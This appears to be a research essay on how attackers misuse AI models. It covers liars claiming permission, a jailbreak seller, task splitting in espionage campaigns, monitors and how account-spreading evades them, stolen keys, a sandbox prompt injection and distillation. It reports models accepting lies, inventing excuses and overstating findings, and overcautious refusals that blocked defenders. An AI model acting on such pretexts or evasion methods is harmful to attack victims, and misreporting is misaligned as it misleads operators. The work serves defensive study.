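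As the requests continued, the model began to object, and it kept objecting even though the operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines and the traffic was simulated. By then the basic tool existed. The late refusals still had some value because the operator understood little of the code and had to argue with the model to get anything repaired. Talos thinks the operator could have started selling attacks, but does not report any.

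The second operator ran a bulk-mail business with tens of millions of addresses, many of them old or from other companies' customers. To find out which still worked, the system sent each one a real message about a privacy policy or an account update, with an invisible image that showed when someone opened the message. When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model distinguished cleaning a company's own mailing list from writing to strangers. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent", since an account update implies that the recipient has an account.

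When the operator argued about the law, the model conceded some points but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to about 50 million former users of the company's own site, and the model dropped the objection, concluding that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested an excuse the operator had not thought of, that the names of other companies on the data files were just internal labels. Elsewhere in the logs, the operator had described those files as separate audiences, including 20 million shoppers from another business.

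These two lies called for different defences. Nothing in the first operator's opening request disproved the story about home networks, so the model could have caught the lie only by asking for proof or by stopping sooner once the televisions came up. The mailer's story conflicted with the names on the data files, which the model had just been discussing, so more careful reading could have caught that lie without any outside check.

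### Refusals, skill and results

In another case, a Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency applications that run inside Telegram. The model refused, and the operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, failed, and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Talos found that the operation copied one application's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records.

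This is displacement, and here the safeguard apparently only caused a delay. But if the criticism of red-teaming is right, capable attackers should take the easier path from the start, yet most of the hackers in the study used closed models, according to Axios. They may have preferred the quality of those models, or found it easier to lie to them than to set up another model. The result may also reflect where Talos looked, since programs such as Claude Code usually connect to closed models.

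Operators' skill limited what they got out of AI. Novices could produce working malware but struggled to improve or repair it, while experts built what Talos calls "astonishing" capabilities. A French-speaking operator with moderate programming skills used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system's target list had 9,180 internet hosts, and the files Talos recovered contained data from 54 of them.

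Talos compares novices with experts, but it does not compare either group with similar people who lacked AI, so the study does not measure uplift. One case suggests uplift was sometimes small. A Turkish-speaking operator mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with 582 miners connected at the peak. The operator broke in by trying blank, default and weak passwords on file-sharing programs. AI helped run the operator's servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect AI to the mining tools.

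### What the logs leave out

Everyone in this collection was careless enough to expose the files, so careful criminals are missing. Criminals who used no AI are also missing, and there may be many of them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their toolkits. It is hard to tell which way the absence of careful criminals skews the results, because they may know better jailbreaks, or they may run their own models and need none.

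Talos also doesn't say how many logs its "significant" collection holds, how many requests the models refused or how many operators gave up. Twenty successful lies, for example, could come from 25 attempts or 2,000. The study supports the claim that simple lies often worked for these people, but it doesn't provide enough data to calculate an attack success rate.

The finding that nobody used elaborate tricks also depends on the size of the collection. Talos describes about ten operations in detail. If one criminal in ten used engineered prompts, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a random sample of a hundred would almost always include at least one. Talos probably read far more than ten logs, but those logs were not a random sample.

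Even if the finding is taken at face value, much of jailbreak testing is still relevant. Axios calls the false claims "simple jailbreaks", and Cisco Talos' podcast episode *I Pay You $200 a Month!* lists jailbreak attempts among the topics the researchers discussed. Both use "jailbreak" in a broad sense that includes plain lies. In that sense these criminals routinely jailbroke models, and a red team that tests whether a model refuses a liar is testing a method they used. The logs are mainly evidence against devoting most of the effort to encodings and optimised strings of characters.

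Tests of engineered prompts also have some value, because criminals may avoid such prompts only while lying to the model works. If a developer made its models much harder to deceive, some attackers would presumably turn to engineered prompts, and the developer would want to know how well those work.

### The seller called Trim

Some criminals already use jailbreaks. Bitsight, a security company, found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating on criminal forums. The most detailed recent case is in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks. It describes a Russian-speaking seller with the handle Trim, who posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a criminal forum. Maor dates the post to 13 March 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives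 31 March.

The guide named six methods. In one, which resembled the pretexts in the Talos logs, the user built up a false professional identity before making the harmful request. Another, more technical method changed the model's instructions so that it would analyse code without considering its purpose. For requests that Claude still refused, Trim recommended several other models, including one with its restrictions removed.

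On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for weaknesses. According to the forum post, the product used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious flaws, with instructions adapted from a leaked set for Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A second model wrote the reports, and fourteen other scanning tools did more of the work. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help make money from the product.

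Nearly all of this rests on what Trim told potential customers. Trim claimed that one method worked 90% of the time but published no test of it, though another forum user confirmed the methods. Maor names no buyers or victims, and calls the tool "commercially deployed" although the June post was still recruiting testers. It is also unclear how much Claude added to the fourteen other tools. The case is good evidence that criminals put effort into jailbreaks and try to sell the results, though it is weak evidence of how much harm followed.

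The recovered logs could also miss jailbreaks that a specialist worked out once and built into a product, because the product's customers never have to type them. A customer might enter only a website's address, and that customer's files would then contain no engineered prompt, even if the product depended on one. The absence of such prompts from criminals' own machines is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that criminals don't use them.

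### Testing claims of permission

To test the approach used by the operators in the Talos logs, a red team would have to check how a model responds when someone claims to have permission. One way is to make the same request with and without the claim and compare the results. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on AI systems that attack computer networks, found that open models that decline plainly offensive instructions given on their own went ahead in up to 99% of decisions when the task description called the work an authorized test.

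A model has no way to check such a claim from the conversation alone. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a case in which a user claimed to be the model's developer. The model correctly answered that it could not confirm this, and the user then asked it to devise a test. The model wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer, graded the replies and declared the user verified. It still refused to hand over passwords and other secrets. A red team should therefore record separately whether a model accepts a false claim and whether it then does anything dangerous.

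Refusing everyone who claims permission would stop people whose job is to find flaws and investigate attacks, as well as the liars. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that it was hard to see how to support legitimate testers while keeping criminals out.

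A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether the user is honest. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help defenders, searched prompts for eleven terms that suggest the user has permission, such as "authorized", "blue team" and "pentest". That is a reasonable way to sort research data, but a criminal can use the same terms.

The check therefore has to happen outside the model, as *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* also argues. Before letting its agent attack a website, a company could make users prove they control it, such as by placing a code on it. For a public bug bounty, the software could look up the programme's rules and block any target they exclude. The red team would try to get the agent to attack a system without passing the check. It should also count how many honest testers the check blocks, since a safeguard that blocks everybody would otherwise get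 a perfect score.

### Testing a long project

Ownership checks would not have settled the mailing case, where the question was whose customers the addresses belonged to. To catch that operator, a model had to keep track of what the project files contained. A test could plant a contradiction early in a project, offer a false explanation later, and check whether the model detects the contradiction. A test based on the botnet operator would continue past the first few requests and record how much of the tool had been built when the model first objected.

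IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that Cisco's attacks on open-weight models succeeded two to ten times as often when they ran over several messages in one conversation as when they used only one message. Many of criminals' real projects also run over several sessions, but *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks stop after one. Such a benchmark would miss the false authorization that the Russian-speaking fraudster saved in one session and relied on in the next.

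*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing a whole project. It gives nine coding agents a series of routine-looking work requests from a pretend insider who never states a harmful aim. It records how the agents handle each request and checks whether the finished software contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The insider is trying to sabotage an employer's software, while the criminals in the logs were building their own tools, but the same test design would work for both.

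Developers can also look for misuse across sessions while people are using their models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that compares each new request with related activity in other sessions and accounts. In simulated traffic, it identified misuse up to 31% faster than well-tuned ordinary monitors. It covers only the traffic that passes through it, so a developer using one could no longer have tracked the Spanish-speaking operator once the work moved to another company's model or a private machine.

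## Chained tools and split tasks in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service by a more professional group than the criminals in the Talos logs, who had carelessly exposed their own files. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

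Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state with high confidence. Its report did not include the evidence for this attribution. It also left out technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which would have let others search their own records for the group. Outsiders therefore have to take most of the account on trust.

### How the group and the model divided the work

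The group built scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets the model use tools and carry out many steps by itself. The scaffolding broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, passed them to separate instances of Claude, collected the results and moved on to the next stage. The tools were mostly free programs that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. It mainly wrote code for these connections and developed little new malware.

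A person started each attack by choosing the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tested where they worked, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. People decided whether to use the credentials on sensitive systems and which data to take. In a shorter post of the same title (2025), Anthropic estimates that people made four to six such decisions per campaign.

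Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes checking the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. These figures don't measure uplift, meaning how much Claude added to what the group could already do. To measure that, Anthropic would have to estimate what the group could have done with its own hackers and ordinary automation, both of which a state-sponsored group presumably has.

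Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Why no single request need look harmful

Claude's training should lead it to refuse a plain request to break into a government ministry. The operators got around this partly by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, much like the criminals who told models they had permission. They also hid the full plan from the instances of Claude that did the work, so each job, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

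Task decomposition means splitting a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. It suits hacking particularly well because, as in the Talos logs, honest testers and intruders make many of the same requests, and a request to scan a server doesn't show whether the owner agreed. The plan that connected the steps was in the group's own software, where Claude could not see it.

Anthropic calls this jailbreaking, which is correct in the broad sense. The longer report mentions "carefully crafted prompts" but doesn't print any, so it is unclear whether the group also used jailbreaks in the narrow sense.

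The case is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that capable attackers don't bother with well-guarded models. A state-sponsored group chose Claude even though it could have run an open-weight model in private. But Anthropic could only have discovered a group that used Claude, so the case can't show how common that choice is.

Refusals did not stop the campaign. Anthropic's detection systems eventually picked it up because the activity went on for so long. A red team that sends a model one forbidden request at a time doesn't test those systems, which further supports the charge.

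### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably left out many people who tried something briefly and gave up.

The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 tactics, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

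| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The study doesn't show why so few did. Some may have preferred to do that part themselves, Claude may have refused to help others, and many may never have got into a network.

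Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage followed or could have followed. They added these parts because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worried a defender should be and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

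The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could even explain all of it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in both periods half the attackers are low-risk and half are higher-risk, and that Anthropic always catches 40% of the low-risk ones. If it catches 20% of the higher-risk ones in the first period and 50% in the second, their share of banned accounts rises from 20/(20 + 40), or 33%, to 50/(50 + 40), or 56%, although the attackers haven't changed. The study also found that users asked for more help with work inside networks, such as finding valid accounts, and less with phishing. That is some evidence of a real change, but better detection of serious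 attackers could produce the same pattern.

### What a count of techniques misses

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques from 13 of the 14 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a range similar to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across the study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²). Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

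Anthropic devised the score and already regarded GTG-1002 as exceptional, so the score of 100 isn't independent evidence that the group was dangerous. The unremarkable number of techniques is more informative. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolding, which let Claude carry out one technique after another with little human help, something ATT&CK has no entry for.

Tests that score single answers have the same gap. Suppose a model performs each step of an attack correctly 95% of the time. It will complete all the steps of a ten-step attack about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the scaffolding detects each failure and repeats the step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the full attack about 98% of the time. The model would score 95% on a test of single answers in both cases. The improvement depends on recognising failures, which is why Claude's false reports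 were a handicap for GTG-1002.

A model that refuses one step out of ten stops the attack only if the attacker can't rephrase the request, do that step by hand or give it to another model. To find out whether a refusal would stop the attack, a red team has to attempt the entire job and record how far it gets and how much human help the model needs.

### A Russian campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a later espionage campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones. The group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government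 authority in North Africa.

The group used AI at every stage, from choosing people to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust these automated routines. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic says a group like this could, "at least in theory", replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. A test that asked a model for malware only once would not measure that speed.

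According to the same report, GTG-1002's approach has spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including people working alone. But the report covers only the most notable cases, so it doesn't show how common this approach is among attackers in general.

### Experiments with split tasks

Researchers had studied task decomposition before these campaigns. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) considered an attacker with two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that accepts them. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a job to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

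In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The experiment used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. The strong model wrote a secure program, the weak model added the flaw, and GPT-4 judged the result. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at most. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B as the weak model, from 24% alone to 50% with Opus.

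These models are long out of date, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. The problem remains, because someone asked Claude 3 Opus for a secure program and it wrote one, without being tricked. A jailbreak test would correctly have given it an attack success rate of 0%, even though the model made the attack much more likely to succeed. Better refusals can't solve this unless the model also refuses requests for good software.

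Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) directly compared task splitting with jailbreaks in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They needed questions for which an attacker would want a strong model, so they generated 4,800 candidates and removed those that weak models could answer or that safety-trained models didn't refuse. They also required several strong, permissive models to agree on the answer. This left 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The table shows how often an attacker got the right answer from four of the models they tested.

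| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak did as well as splitting or better. This fits the weakest-link model. GPT-5's developer had made jailbreaks much less useful, and a red team that tried only jailbreaks would have reported 19%, but an attacker who switched to splitting could still get about half the answers.

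The 51% exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed, because a model that refuses gets no marks, while an attacker who guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right. The fairer comparison is with the weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting made answers worse on harmless questions that the strong model would have answered directly, so an attacker has little reason to split a task when a direct request works.

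Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether an attack's success depends on how the parts of a harmful project reach the model. They used two projects, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon, that experts had already divided into parts. Nine recent models each received the parts in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, and in separate conversations, with 20 runs of each combination (1,080 in total). The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs with one prompt, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate conversations.

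The averages hide large differences between models, and splitting tasks made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. A run counted as a success if it produced half the items on a checklist, so an attacker whose run succeeded might still lack an essential part. Isak and Dressman did not test how much of the same material a web search would provide.

### Chains of harmless actions

An agent can also do damage through a series of actions that are each harmless on their own. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built 483 cases in which an agent with access to someone's files, email or bank account gets a series of ordinary requests, and only the last action causes harm. In one case, three requests to tidy up storage led the agent to destroy the only copy of an important document. Across eight models, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average when the attacker had up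 to three attempts at the last step.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the agents did not carry out the earlier steps themselves. The researchers gave them an invented history in which they had already done so. When the researchers made only the final request, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain in the same group of cases. Most of the successes therefore didn't need a chain, and many of these agents would carry out a harmful request made on its own.

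The attacker in those tests also knew exactly what the agent could reach. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test with real tools, in which the attacker had to find this out. The success rate was 35.5% with a chain planned in advance and 12.5% without one. The chain made more difference than in the larger tests, but this one covered only 32 tasks and one model, GPT-4.1.

The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of the entire conversation before each action. The attack's success rate on the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third attempt it was back up to 86.7%, so a test that stopped after one attempt would have greatly overrated this defence.

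### Monitoring across requests

If each request looks harmless, a developer has to look at several together. The simplest way is to have a second model, called a monitor, read each conversation as it develops and flag it if it looks suspicious. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of such a monitor on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the split attacks.

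Timing the alarms was harder. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it achieved the attacker's goal. The best monitor's alarms were well timed in only about half the split attacks, mostly because they came too early. An early alarm still stops the attack, so it is a milder failure than a missed attack. But the staff who review the alarm then have to decide what to do about a user for whom the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful. The monitors also often raised alarms when the agent was about to refuse anyway.

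A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high on a real service, where most people are honest. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

An attacker who starts a new conversation for each part of an attack can evade a monitor that reads only one conversation. Isak and Dressman tested a monitor that tracks each user across conversations. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs, and the monitor records which of them the model has supplied to the user. It flags the user once the model has supplied enough components for one attack. This monitor found 75% of attacks, while one that judged each conversation separately found 44.6%. It can't detect an attack that the experts didn't think of, and it relies on the attacker using the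 same account throughout.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* drops the second assumption by building an attack in which one model plans a hacking task and gives the parts to agents on separate accounts. The planner, an open-weight model, solved none of the hard tasks alone, but solved 37 to 40% of them by directing stronger GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the full task. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack when the parts were in one conversation, but only 20% when they were spread across accounts.

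The researchers' own monitor looks more closely at similar requests from different accounts when suspicious ones build up. They tested it by hiding attacks among 100 times as much harmless traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. Their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, while an ordinary one with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the researchers' monitor caught more than 80%. The researchers say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem, and a large AI company would have far more harmless traffic than they simulated.

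Six red-teamers also spent two months attacking this monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who attempt them tend to reuse versions of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. It becomes more effective as an attacker makes more attempts, but a test that treats each prompt in isolation can't measure this.

### What a provider cannot see

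Like Anthropic's figures, all these monitors are limited to what a company can see on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on GTG-1002, writing that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". It suggested that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, which is plausible, but Anthropic's data can't confirm it.

The 832 accounts include only attackers who used Claude, were caught and left enough detail to analyse. They might belong to most of the people who misused Claude for hacking that year or to a small fraction of them, and the study gives no way to estimate the total. Its finding that 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code therefore doesn't mean that 80% of hackers who use AI prefer such tools.

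The same gap makes good news hard to interpret. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have moved to other models or misused these without getting caught. Anthropic's records would look the same whether the safeguards reduced harm or only displaced it to other models.

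Splitting a job between different companies' models makes the problem worse. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the developer of the strong model would have seen only a request for a secure program, so even a perfect monitor at that developer would have found nothing harmful. The harmful edit came from a weak model that an attacker could run in private.

Files from attackers' own machines, such as the Talos logs, can fill part of this gap, but groups like GTG-1002 are probably too careful to expose theirs. Companies can also compare what they know about suspicious users, and Anthropic says it shares findings with others in the industry. Sharing this information could help them follow an attacker from one commercial service to another, but not onto a private machine.

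## Stolen keys, resellers and switching between models

Attackers need access to a company's model before they can send it a harmful prompt. Anthropic charges for access, refuses to serve some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and bans accounts it catches breaking its rules. Many of the people described in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked hard to get past these barriers.

Attackers often wanted an API key, a secret code that gives a program paid access to a model. The AI company bills the key's owner for whatever the program does and normally assumes that the owner sent the requests. Owners sometimes leave keys by mistake in public code, phone apps or websites, and thieves search those places constantly. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run the model for free, and stay hidden because the activity appears under the owner's name.

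### The trade in access

Thieves often sell keys through brokers to resellers, who offer the public cheap access to well-known models. When one stolen key runs out, the reseller replaces it with another. Resellers also open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, collected keys on a large scale. Anthropic tracks them as GTG-50014. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. The affiliates also took AI keys from companies they broke into and used them to run further attacks. They used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, in effect at its owner's expense, and during that time they broke into a French retail chain.

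The resellers' customers can become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

These details come from Anthropic, but outsiders have found the same market. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes a campaign that looked for exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, though a single automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions.

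In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. The operators of 15 of the resellers gave no verifiable identity. The study doesn't show where the resellers got their access, so some may have paid for it, although the AI companies' terms forbid resale.

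Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers on eight models each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the known characteristics of the model the customer had paid for. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but what the resellers sold under that name answered about 37% correctly. In safety tests, the resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly double. A researcher who buys access this way may therefore publish an attack success rate for a model that never received the prompts.

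### A month on stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for keys, tested each one and spread requests across those that worked, mixing its requests with the real owners' traffic.

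Working alone, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. About 140,000 records were stolen from one campaign-management platform, and some included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen material with data from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

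A stolen key usually doesn't change what the model refuses, so the hacktivist still had to get Claude to help, and Anthropic doesn't explain how. The exception would be a key from a customer who has permission to use a restricted model, and Anthropic reports that some groups target such customers. For everyone else, the main advantage of a stolen key is that if the company blocks it, the owner loses service and the thief can switch to another key. A monitor that follows each user over time, like the one Isak and Dressman tested, would also attribute the thief's requests to the key's owner.

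Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model gives a forbidden answer on 6% of attempts. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and the company blocks an account after five. Someone with one account then has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.94⁵) of getting at least one forbidden answer. Someone with ten stolen keys can make 50 attempts, which raises the chance to about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), even though the attack success rate is still 6%.

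### The search for an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel-booking and financial companies, began attacking the AI industry to steal its keys. The first target was an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The attacker planted malicious instructions in material that the sandbox processed, which caused it to expose its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several companies' models. The attacker's software then switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets.

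The attacker next tried a similar method on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attacks worked. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys came from its customers and that nobody broke into its own systems.

This case is some evidence against the claim that capable attackers have easier options than the best-guarded models. Someone who could already use several companies' models for free still spent days trying to reach a better, unreleased one. It is unclear why, since they may have wanted to sell access to the model or use it themselves. But the models they could use for free were evidently not a good enough substitute.

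The first break-in also used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. AI red teams often test this method on chatbots and agents. Here it worked on a system that the vendor had set up for evaluations, and it did serious harm because that system held working keys. A red team that tested only the vendor's product would have missed both problems.

### Copying a model through ordinary requests

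Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is a standard way to build a capable model cheaply, and developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

Most of the requests look innocent. Like paying customers' requests, they are for code, data analysis or help with a long task, and no single answer does any harm. Anthropic objects to the number of requests, the fake accounts that send them and how the other company uses the answers. It attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies and gives totals for five of them.

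| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of it. Anthropic says that of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

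Spreading requests over many accounts makes them hard to notice. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is light use for a programmer. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time.

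Some of the companies also used engineered prompts. Claude normally shows users at most a summary of its reasoning, partly because the full text is useful for training other models. One company in effect red-teamed Claude by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting the full text. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The Talos logs contained no engineered prompts. The difference may be that these companies wanted something a simple lie couldn't get them and had the staff to look for tricks that could.

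Anthropic has a safety argument as well as a commercial one against training other models on Claude's answers, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to those models. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. If that holds generally, a model could refuse every dangerous request and its other answers could still be used to train a dangerous model.

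### The Chinese reply

The Chinese government had already answered similar accusations from the United States. In early September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy (Caixin Global, 2026). Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report. The day before Anthropic published it, China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that have distilled Chinese models. It also accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly and threatened countermeasures.

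Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the agencies' reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Tian Feng replied more directly to an earlier accusation by Anthropic against Alibaba, calling it an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later added to its list. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

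The defence that distillation is normal has some merit, but it doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen cards, or the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their customers' data to Claude. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies but had not decided on any penalty, and that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly.

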